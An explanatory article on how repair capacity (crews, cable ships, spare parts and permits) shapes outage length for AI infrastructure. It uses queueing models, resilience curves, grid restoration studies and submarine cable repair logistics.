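# Repair capacity and the resilience of AI infrastructure

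## What repair capacity is and why it may limit AI infrastructure

Repair capacity is the people, ships, tools, spare parts, factory slots and permissions available to return broken equipment to service. AI infrastructure is the equipment needed for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the power grids and submarine cables that serve those data centres, and the factories that make the chips. All of it breaks from time to time. Owners usually prepare by buying sturdier equipment, or more of it. People who study cables and grids have pointed out that the length of a disruption can also depend on how soon a scarce ship, crew or spare part reaches the damage.

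No single text or author has established that repair capacity limits AI infrastructure as a whole. Parts of the argument appear in research on power grids, papers from the submarine cable industry and military commentary, but these sources do not all support the same conclusion.

### What one AI request depends on

When someone in Kenya sends a question to a chatbot whose servers are in Europe, the answer depends on six kinds of equipment, each with its own repairers.

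- An accelerator, a chip such as a GPU built for the calculations AI models need, develops a fault in its memory or connections, and a data-centre technician swaps it for a spare.
- The data centre loses a cooling unit, a power supply or a network switch, and the operator's staff or the manufacturer's engineers fix or replace it.
- The large transformer that lowers the grid's voltage for the site suffers an insulation failure, and the manufacturer or a specialist contractor repairs it or installs another.
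- The grid loses a line to a falling tree, and a utility's dispatchers should send someone to watch the wire, then a tree crew, then a construction crew, the sequence that Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues (2025) give in *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system*.
- A submarine cable parts under a dragged anchor, and a repair ship hooks it, hauls it on deck and replaces the damaged stretch with spare cable, as TeleGeography's *You've read a lot on cable breaks lately* describes.
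- The chip factory stops when one of its machines fails, and the company that built the machine sends engineers to fix it.

A stopped chip factory cuts the supply of new accelerators, including replacements, some months later, but it does not interrupt the question from Kenya. The repairers also have very little in common. A cable ship cannot repair a substation, for example, so AI infrastructure has several separate stocks of repair capacity.

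### Repair, redundancy and new construction

*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) calls a system's ability to re-establish performance quickly after a disruption its "restorative capacity". Examples include sending out repair teams, fitting spare parts and ordering missing ones. Repair capacity is the stock of resources behind that ability, separate from the asset itself. Two owners who lose identical transformers to identical faults can wait very different times for a replacement if one has a spare on site and the other has to join a manufacturer's queue.

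Redundancy means having extra equipment or routes that carry the load when others fail. Engineers write "N+1" for one more unit than the job needs. Redundancy works immediately, while repair takes hours or months, but without repair each failure leaves less of it. A site with N+1 cooling units that loses one has no spare until someone fixes the broken unit.

A common-cause failure is one event, such as a storm, a fire or an attack, that breaks several things at once. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are an example. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, applies a stricter test in its failure records: two or more components must fail or degrade through a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them, within a period short enough to put the system's task in doubt. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* warns that reliability models that omit such events can dangerously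 underestimate risk, because the backup fails along with the thing it backs up. Repair is also harder because several broken assets need the same crews and spares at the same time.

Capacity to build new assets can grow without any increase in the capacity to repair existing ones. According to Tinsley (2026) in *Maritime Market*, demand for new power and telecoms cables is driving a major expansion of the world's cable-laying fleet, including Nexans Electra, which can lay four cables at once. Yet *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair* (CCRC, 2026), from an Australian government centre for cable resilience, lists pressure on cable fleet capacity among the reasons governments are now worrying about repair. A new laying ship shortens an outage only if it is suited to repair work and its owner will take it off a construction contract.

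### The resilience curve

Researchers use a resilience curve to plot service against time during a disruption and the recovery from it. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications, traces the curve to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues. In the original version, service drops instantly and recovery begins at once, in a roughly straight line, so the lost service forms a triangle. Later researchers added a flat bottom, which turns the triangle into a trapezoid, because service may stay degraded for some time before restoration starts (*Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, 2023).

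The trapezoid's area is the total service lost. If service falls by an amount D, stays down for a time W and then climbs back steadily over a time R, then

lost service = D × (W + R/2).

Suppose a data centre loses 40 megawatts of computing load, waits 20 days for a part, and then restores the load steadily over 10 days. The total loss is 40 × (20 + 10/2) = 1,000 megawatt-days. If the part had been in stock, the loss would have been 200 megawatt-days. Hardening and redundancy mostly reduce the load lost (D), while repair capacity affects the time spent down (W) and the time spent recovering (R).

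Repair time determines how long an asset is out of use, but it determines how long service is out only where there is no alternative route. If a subsea cable breaks and traffic can move to another cable, service recovers before the broken one is repaired. A single repair may also not be enough to restore service. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes, 2024) points out that fixing one fault on a power network may not restore power to anyone, because every other fault between that point and the power source must be fixed too. Similarly, repairing a data centre's servers does not restore service while the transformer that supplies them is still broken.

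The curve also depends on what the analyst plots. For computing, the analyst could plot working accelerators, requests answered or the delay before each answer, and each would recover at a different rate. In *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019), a study of the near-collapse of California's Oroville dam in 2017, the dam's measured resilience depended on whether its function was defined as storing water or releasing it, and on the timescale.

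### Where the claim comes from

*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) argues that an attacker can disrupt global communications by damaging cables in several places faster than the repair system can restore them. Each break uses up spare capacity on the surviving routes and lengthens the queue for repair ships. Past some rate of damage, the queue grows without limit, however sturdy each cable is. The paper adds that existing ships may be unavailable, since the operators of Chinese-controlled repair ships could refuse to send them during a conflict over Taiwan.

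This argument is about rates but includes no wartime measurements of them. Nikolich and Gallo say the peacetime system works well, and CCRC says the same of commercial repair under normal conditions. The case for more repair capacity therefore depends mostly on the risk of clustered damage. Even so, *IAB WG1 Recommendations* (2026), from an advisory body convened by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls for incentives to expand the supply of repair vessels and spare parts.

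### A version that could be false

The testable claim is that adding repair capacity would shorten the outage after damage more than adding or hardening assets would. A fair test would compare equal spending on each option for the same event.

A test of whether repair capacity limits AI infrastructure should count only crews, ships, tools and spares already in stock as repair capacity. The current definition also includes permissions and factory slots, so almost any wait is a wait for repair capacity, and the claim is nearly true by definition. Under the narrower definition, slow permits and slow manufacturing are rival explanations for a wait.

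Nobody has run this test on AI infrastructure. The closest study is of power grids. In *The improvement in transmission resilience metrics from reduced outages or faster restoration*, Ahmad, Dobson and colleagues (2025) used records of real storms to calculate the effects of hardening and better repair. To represent hardening, they deleted a random 10% of the outages, repeated this 10,000 times, and averaged the results. To represent better repair, they kept every outage and made restoration 10% faster. The table gives the time from the first restoration until 95% of the outages had ended.

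| Event | Actual hours | With 10% fewer outages | With 10% faster restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ida, 2021 | 457.8 | −2.2% | −10.0% |
| Midwest derecho (windstorm), 2020 | 431.6 | −6.8% | −10.0% |
| 15 large Midwest events, 2015–2021, average | 147.7 | +1.4% | −10.0% |
| The six thunderstorms among them, average | 223.5 | +2.7% | −10.0% |

These results partly favor repair, but the last column follows directly from the assumption. The hardening column is more informative. The end of a big event depends on a few slow restorations (12 of 225 outages in Ida), and deleting outages at random rarely removes them. A utility that hardened exactly those slow-to-fix assets might do much better.

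Hardening and faster repair each cut total loss, measured as transmission capacity out multiplied by days, by about 10%. This result also follows almost directly from the trapezoid formula, in which cutting D by a tenth has the same effect as cutting both W and R by a tenth. The choice between them would depend on the cost of each cut, which Ahmad and colleagues do not compare. Hardening also lowered the peak number of lines and other elements out at once by 10 to 15%, which faster repair could not do.

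Results for local distribution grids are similar, but the margin is smaller. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2024) used six years of data from one US utility. It found that restoring power 10% faster would have cut the chance of an outage event costing customers more than $3.3 million by 22%, compared with 12% for wind hardening that reduced outage rates by 10%. But hardening also prevents some events, so the yearly number of expensive events would have fallen by 17% with hardening and 22% with faster repair. The data included only about 37 such events, of which faster repair would have avoided roughly eight and hardening roughly six.

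*Towards using utility data to quantify how investments would have increased...* (2023), an earlier study of wind damage to local grids by the same two researchers, separates starting repairs sooner from working through them faster. In one area, small events lasted 2.7 hours on average, including 2.4 hours before the first restoration. Large events lasted 47 hours, including 3 hours before the first restoration. Cutting the time to first restoration by around 70 to 75% reduced outage hours by 75% in small events and by 10% in large ones. Small outages are therefore mostly W and large ones mostly R, so extra repair capacity has to start repairs sooner in small outages and work through them faster in large ones.

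Hardening, however, can cut outage hours much more than faster repair if somebody pays for enough of it. *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* (2026) estimates that burying 80% of one overhead circuit would have cut its outage hours by 35%, while a separate calculation gives a 4.5% cut for 10% faster restoration. Burying most of a line is a far bigger undertaking than speeding up crews by a tenth, so these figures are not enough to rank the two approaches either.

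The grid studies all assume that repairs get faster, but it is less certain that more crews would achieve this. Pandey and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, compared nine storms and found that extra crews did not always improve the response. One storm with 1,126 outages took 49,549 crew hours. Another had more outages (1,267) but took fewer crew hours (42,399), and customers lost fewer hours of power. More scattered damage, harder terrain or a bad forecast could explain the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extra crews are useless, but it does mean that the number of crews is a poor measure of repair speed.

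### Four rival explanations

AI infrastructure may be vulnerable mainly because it depends on a few assets, rather than because repairs are slow. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds chokepoints and cascading failures where a small number of actors control a flow of AI assets. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) emphasizes the industry's upstream layers, where substitution is hardest. If concentration is the main problem, the harm from a failure should track the failed asset's share of world supply more closely than its repair time. A long shortage after a chip plant failed and resumed production within a week would be good evidence for this explanation.

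Too little redundancy is a different problem, since even a modest asset can be the only one a place has. Testimony to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2025) described the industry's defence as including repair ships, dozens of new cables and geographically diverse landing stations, with the cables and stations built so that data always has a backup path. A lack of redundancy would be evident if two countries suffered the same break and waited equally long for a ship, but only the one without a second route went offline.

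Permits can also delay repairs. Sheryl Ong of the cable-ship company Global Marine told Scientific American that getting a government's permission to enter its waters can take a month or more. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, compiles repair commencement times (the time from a cable fault to the start of repair work on it) from around the world, and ICPC (2026) says the comparison is meant to encourage more efficient permitting. The committee's members include cable owners and ship operators, who have a reason to blame permits before fleet size. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), written in partnership with the same committee, attributes longer repairs to permits, fragmented rules, scarce vessels and operational constraints, without saying how much each contributes. Port records could help show how often crewed ships with the right cable aboard are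 held up only by permits, a delay that adding ships would not shorten.

Slow manufacturing is the alternative explanation that is hardest to distinguish from limited repair capacity. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats the supply of electrical equipment as a weak point for AI, but it focuses on whether the US grid can meet new demand by 2030 and does not cover repair. Manufacturing is the limit if crews are available but have no equipment to install, and if outages last about as long as the lead time, the time from ordering equipment to its delivery. But a spare bought years earlier would end the same outage in the time it takes to move and connect it, even if manufacturing were no faster. A long outage is therefore a failure of repair capacity if compatible spares exist, and a result of slow manufacturing if they do not.

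## How repair queues and spare parts set the length of an outage

Engineers describe how dependable equipment is by its availability, the share of time it works. Availability depends on two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the equipment runs before it breaks, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of service, including all waiting.

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

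A submarine cable that runs for an average of 1,000 days between faults and takes an average of 20 days to return to service is available 98.0% of the time. If each repair also has to wait 42 days for a ship, availability falls to 94.2%. Availability depends only on the ratio of the average running time between faults to the average outage length, so halving the outage length raises it as much as doubling the running time.

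Repair time has five parts: detecting and locating the fault, waiting for a crew and parts, getting permission, travelling to the site, and doing the hands-on work. Extra crews mainly shorten the wait. They may also shorten the travel if their base is closer, but they don't speed up getting permission or finding the fault.

### Little's law

Suppose a region has 30 cable faults a year, and each takes 62 days to fix, counting from the fault. On average about five cables are then broken at any moment (30 × 62/365 = 5.1). This is an application of Little's law, which relates the average number of items in a queueing system (L) to the rate at which they arrive (λ) and the average time each spends there (W):

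L = λ × W

By Little's law, the average number of broken cables equals the fault rate times the average length of an outage. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof, which can be applied to a period of length T that begins and ends with no cables broken. If N faults occur in that period, and A is the area under a graph of the number of broken cables against time, then the fault rate is N/T and the average number broken is A/T. The average outage is A/N, because each day a cable is broken adds one day to its outage and one to A. Multiplying N/T by A/N gives A/T.

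The law holds whatever order repairs are made in and whether or not faults arrive at a steady rate, so it applies to a storm as well as to a quiet year. The area A is also the area of the resilience curve if every broken asset counts equally.

Little's law also gives the workload of a repair fleet. If each of the 30 faults needs 20 ship-days (both figures are assumed), the year's work is 600 ship-days, which keeps 600/365 = 1.64 ships busy on average. A single ship would fall further behind every year. Utilisation, which is this workload divided by the number of ships, is 82% with two ships and 55% with three.

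### Why a third ship helps so much

Two ships have 730 ship-days a year for 600 ship-days of work. Faults come at irregular intervals, though, and idle days in a quiet month can't be used in a busy one. Any fault that occurs while both ships are at work has to wait, and the fleet takes a long time to clear the queue because only 18% of its time is spare.

*Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains that the Erlang C formula gives the share of time for which every server (here, every ship) is busy, which is also the chance that a new fault has to wait. The formula assumes that faults occur at random and independently, that any ship can do any job, and that repair times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones.

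Let c be the number of ships, μ the number of repairs one ship completes per day, a = λ/μ the workload, and ρ = a/c the utilisation. Then

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ))

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

The denominator of the second fraction is the fleet's spare repair capacity, which is the number of repairs it could complete per day minus the number of faults that arrive per day. For two ships, a = 1.64 and X = 7.59, so P(wait) = 7.59/(1 + 1.64 + 7.59) = 0.74. The two ships can complete 0.1 repairs per day and 0.082 faults arrive per day, so the mean wait is 0.74/0.018, or about 42 days. A third ship cuts the mean wait to about 4 days.

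The table adds a much larger system with 200 faults a year, still at 20 ship-days each.

| Fleet | Faults a year | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ships | 30 | 82% | 74% | 42 days |
| 3 ships | 30 | 55% | 29% | 4 days |
| 22 ships in 11 separate pairs | 200 | 50% | 33% | 7 days |
| 15 ships, fully pooled | 200 | 73% | 19% | 1 day |
| 22 ships, fully pooled | 200 | 50% | 0.2% | 6 minutes |

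Adding a third ship would cut the share of faults that wait more than 90 days from 15% to less than 0.1%. This estimate uses a waiting-time distribution that *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives for a quite different kind of queue.

The lower rows show the effect of pooling, where any ship can go to any fault. When twenty-two ships work as separate pairs, some faults wait in one region while ships sit idle in another. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) reviews the mathematics of pooling and gives a rule of thumb that capacity should equal the average workload plus a margin proportional to its square root. A big pool therefore needs a smaller margin for its size than a small one does. But full pooling is an optimistic assumption for ships, since a vessel on the other side of the world cannot finish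 the job in the same 20 days.

On these figures, about half of a pooled fleet of 22 would be at work at any time, and almost no fault would have to wait for a ship. With seven fewer ships, the mean wait would still be under a day. There would therefore be little reason to add ships to a fleet of that size unless distance, restrictions on where ships can work, or faults that arrive together caused delays.

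The 42-day figure also depends on the assumption that repair times vary. If every repair took exactly 20 days, the mean wait with two ships would be roughly half as long, because no unusually long repair could hold up the queue.

Repair speed matters even more where there is a second route. A cable with 1,000 days between faults would be available 94.2% of the time with two ships and 97.6% with three. If a country has two such cables and their outages are independent, both are down for about 30 hours a year with two ships and 5 hours with three. In practice the outages would not be quite independent, because both cables wait in the same repair queue.

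### Ten faults at once

The Erlang C formula describes a long-run average. Now suppose an earthquake breaks ten cables on the same day, each repair takes exactly 20 days, and no further faults occur. Two ships repair the cables in five rounds and finish after 100 days. Three ships need four rounds, with only one ship working in the last, and finish after 80 days.

When ten faults arrive together, the third ship cuts the mean wait by 40%, from 40 days to 24, compared with about 90% when faults arrive at random. It brings the last cable back only 20% sooner. Getting all ten cables back within 20 days would take ten ships, most of which would be idle in an ordinary year.

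Repairing the most important cables first can partly make up for a shortage of ships. If one of the ten cables carries most of the region's traffic, repairing it first restores most of the service after 20 days, even with a single ship.

### How many spares to keep

Spare parts raise a similar problem: how many replacements will be on order or in repair when the next unit fails? Palm's theorem answers it. Hillestad and Carrillo (1980), in *Models and Techniques for Recoverable Item Stockage*, a study for the US Air Force, state it this way. If failures occur at random at an average rate λ, and each unit takes an average time T to repair or replace, then the number of units in repair follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT:

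P(k units in repair) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The average repair time affects the probabilities for the number of units in repair, but the spread of repair times does not. Feeney and Sherbrooke (1966), in *The (s-1,s) Inventory Policy Under Compound Poisson Demand*, used the same idea to set stock levels. They calculated these probabilities, then used them to work out how well each stock level would meet demand.

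For example, a group of 100 large transformers might have one failure a year in total. The owners order a replacement after every failure and want a spare ready for 95% of failures. With s spares, one is ready if no more than s − 1 units are already on order. If the lead time is one year, λT = 1, and the chances that a spare is ready are as follows.

| Spares | Spare ready, one-year lead time | Spare ready, 128-week lead time |
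|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 30% |
| 3 | 92% | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 96% |

The owners need four spares if the lead time is one year and six if it is 128 weeks. The lead time is about two and a half times as long, but the stock grows only by half. This is because much of a small stock covers the risk of more failures than average during the lead time, and that allowance grows more slowly than the average number of failures. If the owners only wanted every site to have a transformer at the same time for 95% of the time, they would need three spares for the one-year lead time and five for the 128-week one.

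Pooling reduces the number of spares needed, just as it does with ships. If ten owners have ten transformers each and keep separate stocks, every owner needs two spares to meet the 95% target with a one-year lead time, for a total of 20. If they share one stock and the transformers are interchangeable, they need four in total.

Palm's theorem requires what Hillestad and Carrillo call "slack repair capacity", which means that every failed unit starts its repair at once, without queueing. *On the Ample Service Assumption of Palm's Theorem in Inventory Modeling* describes the equivalent assumption, that orders do not queue, as "almost never true". For transformers, applying the theorem means assuming that the factory's lead time is fixed. If a disaster sends dozens of extra orders to the same few factories, the lead time gets longer, and the stock calculated from the theorem is too small.

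A stock of spares covers fewer failures when they come in groups, even if the lead time stays fixed. Suppose the same 100 transformers still lose an average of one unit a year, but in disasters that each destroy five units and occur every five years on average. With a one-year lead time, four spares would cover about 65% of failures instead of 98%. Even a full stock would leave one of the five sites waiting, and sometimes a second disaster would strike before the replacements arrived. Meeting the 95% target would take ten spares.

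Real failures seem to be less regular than the simple models assume. Crawford (1988), in *Variability in the Demands for Aircraft Spare Parts*, found "pervasive and important" differences between the Air Force's data and its models, and the number of parts in the repair pipeline varied even more than the number of demands. This evidence comes from aircraft parts rather than transformers, but it is a reason to treat four and six as minimum figures. Crawford (1981), in *Palm's Theorem for Nonstationary Processes*, extended the theorem to one kind of irregularity, showing how to calculate the number of parts in repair when the failure rate changes suddenly, for example at the start of a war.

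### What utility records show

Electric utilities log when each outage starts and ends, so their records can show whether real repairs behave like a queue. In *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) studied outages at four US utilities. They grouped outages that overlapped in time into events, then modelled the time to the first restoration separately from the time between the first and last restorations.

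In events with at least ten outages, the first restoration typically came after one to two hours, and this time varied little with the size of the event. That time covers the crew's response, travel and one repair, so it is the part of the process with the least queueing.

The rest of the restoration took longer in bigger events. Ahmad and Dobson report that this time grows faster than the number of outages, which they take as a sign of problems with coordination and scale, but their fitted formula implies this only for fairly small events. At the first utility, the median rises from about 1 hour for 2 outages to 7 hours for 10, which is more than proportional. It then rises to about 42 hours for 100 outages, a sixfold increase for ten times the outages. At three of the four utilities, the growth becomes less than proportional at about ten outages. A fixed number of crews with a long queue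 would need roughly ten times as long for ten times the work. One plausible reason for the difference is that utilities call in more crews for big events, often from their neighbours.

Within large events, restoration looks more like a queue. Restorations came at a fairly steady rate, a little faster at the start and slower at the end, as they would if busy crews were working through a list. An exponential curve, which many planning models assume, fitted poorly. The rate probably slows at the end because easy fixes and automatic restorations come first.

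*Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (Wang, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used 168,462 outage records from Indianapolis between 2004 and 2024 and found that restoration time rises with the number of outages. In the southern part of the city, its formula gives about 7 hours to restore everything after an event with 10 outages and 36 hours after one with 100. The paper suggests that limited crews explain the increase. This is reasonable, but the records contain no crew numbers, so the study cannot separate a shortage of crews from difficult repairs or blocked roads.

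### The REPAIR metric

Pandey and colleagues did have crew numbers, for nine storms since 2022. They used them to build a score called REPAIR, which is the sum of two logarithms:

- Restoration Efficiency (RE) = log10(crew hours / number of outages)
- Area Index of Resilience (AIR) = log10(customer hours without power / number of customers who lost power)

Lower scores are better. The best of the nine storms scored 1.868. It took 33 crew hours per outage, and the average customer was without power for 2.2 hours. The worst scored 2.876, with 89 crew hours per outage and 8.5 hours without power.

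The score adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so doubling the crew hours exactly cancels halving the time without power. This can produce odd rankings. The average customer waited 1.1 hours in one small storm and 3.4 hours in a larger one, yet the small storm scored slightly worse (2.213 against 2.180) because it used more than three times as many crew hours per outage. REPAIR therefore measures efficiency. A utility that wants the shortest outages and is willing to pay for idle crews should look at AIR alone.

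Pandey and colleagues then estimated how the worst storm would have gone with 10% more crews from the start. They used the real log of 850 outages and 88,923 affected customers, and assumed that 10% more crew hours at any time would cut each outage's restoration time by 10%. They also assumed that all the crews would be released once the last outage ended.

| Measure | Actual storm | Rerun with 10% more crews |
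|---|---|---|
| RE | 1.948 | 1.699 |
| AIR | 0.928 | 0.723 |
| REPAIR | 2.876 | 2.422 |

Converted back from logarithms, the average time without power falls by 38% and crew hours per outage fall by 44%. These reductions are too large for the assumption behind them. If every outage were 10% shorter, customer hours would also fall by 10% and AIR would fall by only 0.046, as the paper calculates for a separate case in which crews work 10% more efficiently. In the rerun, AIR falls by 0.205. The paper does not explain the difference, but its simulation adjusts the running total of restorations every hour, so the speed-up may be compounding. The 10% figure is safer to use.

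Even the 10% is an assumption. If a storm leaves a fixed amount of work and crews are the only limit, 10% more crews finish it in 1/1.1 of the time, which is about 9% less. If crews are waiting for parts or for the wind to drop, adding more saves almost no time. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that difficult access, complex repairs and safety rules could make the assumption wrong, and they leave measuring the effect to future work. The rerun therefore cannot show whether extra crews shorten outages.

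### Scheduling the crews

Much of the research on repair crews is about how a utility can best use the crews it already has. Some of the studies reviewed by Biswas and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem, deciding which crew should do which job and in what order. These studies commonly ignore travel time and assume that all crews are identical. Others also plan the crews' routes, which is more realistic but much harder to compute. That difficulty matters in an emergency, because spending hours looking for the perfect plan delays the repairs.

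The order of repairs depends heavily on the layout of the network. *Dynamic Evaluation of Power Distribution Lines* (Sharifi Moghaddam, Dashti and Ahmadi, 2021) ranks the lines of a small test grid for repair after a hurricane. It gives hospitals and other critical users 100 times the weight of ordinary ones, and credits each line with the value of everything downstream of it. A line's position in the network affected its rank more than the weighting for critical users did. The paper also cites an earlier simulation in which the number of staff affected restoration time considerably, while travel speed and the location of the work affected it only slightly. Travel speed and location probably matter more for repair ships that cross oceans than for trucks in one utility's territory.

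Better information about damage can shorten an outage as much as extra crews can. *Quantifying the Value of Seismic Structural Health Monitoring for Post-Earthquake Recovery* (Liang, Chinesta and colleagues, 2025) simulated an earthquake that damaged 25 components of a test grid, with three repair teams available in every case. With perfect knowledge of the damage, the teams restored full service in 12.4 days. With sensors that judged the damage correctly about 90% of the time, they took 13.0 days. With human inspectors who were right about 70% of the time and needed two days to report, they took 19.1 days, because the inspectors missed some broken components and the teams had to return to fix them. The size of the gap depends partly on the study's assumptions, including that overlooked components take 30% longer to repair, and the 19.1 days come from a single simulated case.

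Repair plans can also affect which assets are worth hardening. In *Multi-stage Resilience Management of Smart Power Distribution Systems*, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2022) chose which utility poles to replace before a hurricane while also planning the switching and repairs afterwards. The best choice of poles could change significantly once they took this response into account. Their model assumes that the operator soon knows which lines are out after the storm, and it leaves out delays for safety checks and coordination with other organisations.

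### Crews that cannot reach the site, and crews with the wrong skills

The queueing formulas also assume that a free crew can start work. Hillestad and Carrillo consider an airbase that cannot send engines away for repair during the first days of a war. Until transport opens, broken engines pile up as fast as they fail, and extra mechanics at the distant workshop make no difference.

The same thing would happen to cables in a closed sea. If a region has 30 cable faults a year and repair ships cannot enter it for 60 days, about five faults accumulate, regardless of the size of the fleet. But fleet size greatly affects how long the recovery takes once the sea reopens. Under the Erlang C assumptions, a fleet of two would need about 225 days on average before either ship was free again, because new faults keep arriving while it repairs the old ones. A fleet of three would need about 44 days.

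When ships can do different jobs, a fleet works like several smaller fleets. Suppose half of the 30 faults need equipment that only one of two ships carries, and the rest need equipment that only the other carries. Total work and total ship-days are unchanged, but each ship now has its own queue, and the mean wait rises from 42 days to 92. In power restoration, one fallen line may also need several kinds of crew in turn, and extra crews of one kind do not make up for a shortage of another. A count of ships or crews will therefore overstate repair capacity unless it is broken down by the jobs each can do.

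## Repairing submarine cables

Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents, according to *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), a joint report by the ITU and the industry's ICPC. A deep-sea cable is 17 millimetres thick, with glass fibres at its centre and a conductor that powers the amplifiers, called repeaters, along the route. Near the coast, owners add steel armour and bury the cable where the seabed allows.

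Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause about 70% of the damage to cables, according to a talk by Kent Bressie, the ICPC's legal adviser, in Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* (2026). He explained that the industry calls any damage that will eventually need repair a "fault", and that some faulty cables still work. Repair ships made 204 repairs in 2024, and only 52% involved a loss of service. Constable (2026), in *Submarine Cable Repair and Maintenance Analysis in the Pacific Islands*, adds that nearly half of all faults are shunt faults, in which damage to the outer sheath lets electric current leak into the sea. These repairs can wait, so owners can save money by scheduling them when a ship has other work nearby.

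### One repair, from fault to service

To locate a break in a cable, engineers at the landing station, where the cable meets the land network, send a pulse of light down the fibre and time its reflection from the break. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reflection that returns after 0.4 milliseconds means the break is 40 kilometres away. *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026) puts the accuracy of this method at about 1 kilometre. For a shunt fault, where the fibre is intact, engineers rely on electrical tests instead. A bad estimate delays the repair, because the ship has to search a longer stretch of seabed and may bring the wrong spares.

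The owner then calls the company that maintains the cable, which chooses a ship, writes a plan of work and lists the parts needed. The crew loads fuel, food and spare cable, usually from a depot in the ship's home port. The spare cable has to match the original's optical and mechanical design, so no single stock fits every cable. Standard joint kits let crews join cables from different makers, but few other parts are interchangeable. Repeaters are the hardest to replace. If the depot has none, a new one takes 12 to 18 months to make, according to Panayamadam.

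While the crew loads the ship, the company applies for permits. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country can set conditions for work in its territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles from its coast. Constable says the treaty requires only a notification for work in the country's exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles. Some governments ask for more, and ITU reports that some even require permits or notices from repair ships that are only passing through their zones, a practice it considers inconsistent with international law. The crew may also need visas, the spares may need customs clearance, and a foreign ship may need a waiver from cabotage rules, which reserve coastal work for a country's own ships.

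At the site, the ship drags a grapnel (a heavy hook) across the seabed until it catches the cable. A cable on the deep seabed has too little slack to reach the surface in one piece, so the crew cuts it and raises the ends one at a time. Technicians remove the damaged part and splice spare cable to one end, then to the other. The ship must stay in one place for 24 hours or more for each joint, and very rough seas make work on deck unsafe. The crew then lowers the cable, and a remotely operated vehicle buries it again if it needs protection.

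The table gives ITU's typical times.

| Step | Typical time | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | 1–3 days | Branched cables, electrical faults |
| Assigning and loading a ship | 3–5 days | Other faults, permits, customs |
| Sailing | 2–5 days | Remote sites (over 10 days) |
| Recovering the cable | Hours to several days | Deep water, deep burial, earthquakes |
| Splicing | 1–3 days | Bad weather, cables with many fibres |
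| Lowering and reburying | 1–2 days | Hard seabed |
| Final tests | Under 1 day | Power problems |

Together, these steps take between about 8 days and just over three weeks. The estimates fit coastal repairs better than deep-water ones. Constable reports that Optic Marine Services, which runs the South Pacific's repair ship, estimates 12 to 16 days at the site alone for a deep-water repair. After the 2011 earthquake off Japan, one ship took more than ten days just to recover a cable, and its crew had to abandon 42 kilometres of it on the seabed.

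The first three steps take 6 to 13 days in total. A ship that reaches the site much later than that either was waiting for something or had an unusually long way to sail.

### How maintenance agreements assign ships

Most cable owners arrange repairs through one of two kinds of agreement. In a maintenance zone, the owners in a region jointly pay for ships on standby in agreed ports and for depots of spare parts. Under a private agreement, a ship operator contracts with individual owners or small groups, and its ship can often take other work between repairs. The owners of a long cable may need to join several agreements.

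ITU lists the ships under each agreement, using figures from S.B. Submarine Systems, a Chinese repair company.

| Agreement | Type | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Zone | 3 |
| Mediterranean | Zone | 2 |
| Two Oceans (based in Cape Town) | Zone | 1 |
| South East Asia and Indian Ocean | Zone | 4 |
| Yokohama (East Asia) | Zone | 3 |
| North America (based in Victoria, Canada) | Zone | 1 |
| Atlantic | Private | 3 |
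| Asia Pacific | Private | 4 |
| E-Marine | Private | 2 |
| South Pacific | Private | 1 |

That makes 24 ships, equivalent to 22 full-time ones because some have contracts for only part of the year. About 70 ships in the world can repair a cable, but many mainly lay new cables or are old ships no longer kept ready for service. The ITU counts only 20 to 25 as dedicated to repair. Constable's count is similar, with 19 ships on full-time maintenance contracts and another 17 that do occasional repairs.

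Under repair agreements, faults are generally repaired in the order they occur. When several cables fail together, the owners also consider whether each fault has interrupted traffic, whether that traffic has another route, and how heavily an island depends on the cable. A shunt fault, which may not interrupt traffic, can therefore be repaired after a break that occurred later.

Repair ships sometimes work outside their own zones. The North American, South East Asian and Yokohama zones have a mutual-aid arrangement, and in 2013 a Yokohama ship repaired a South East Asian cable because every local ship was busy. The ITU estimates that this kind of help typically saves 10 to 14 days.

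The wait for a repair depends as much on where ships are stationed as on how many there are. The Yokohama Zone keeps two ships on standby among ports in China, Japan and South Korea, and they typically reach faults in its core area within 24 to 48 hours. Africa has one permanently stationed repair ship, in Cape Town, which needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent.

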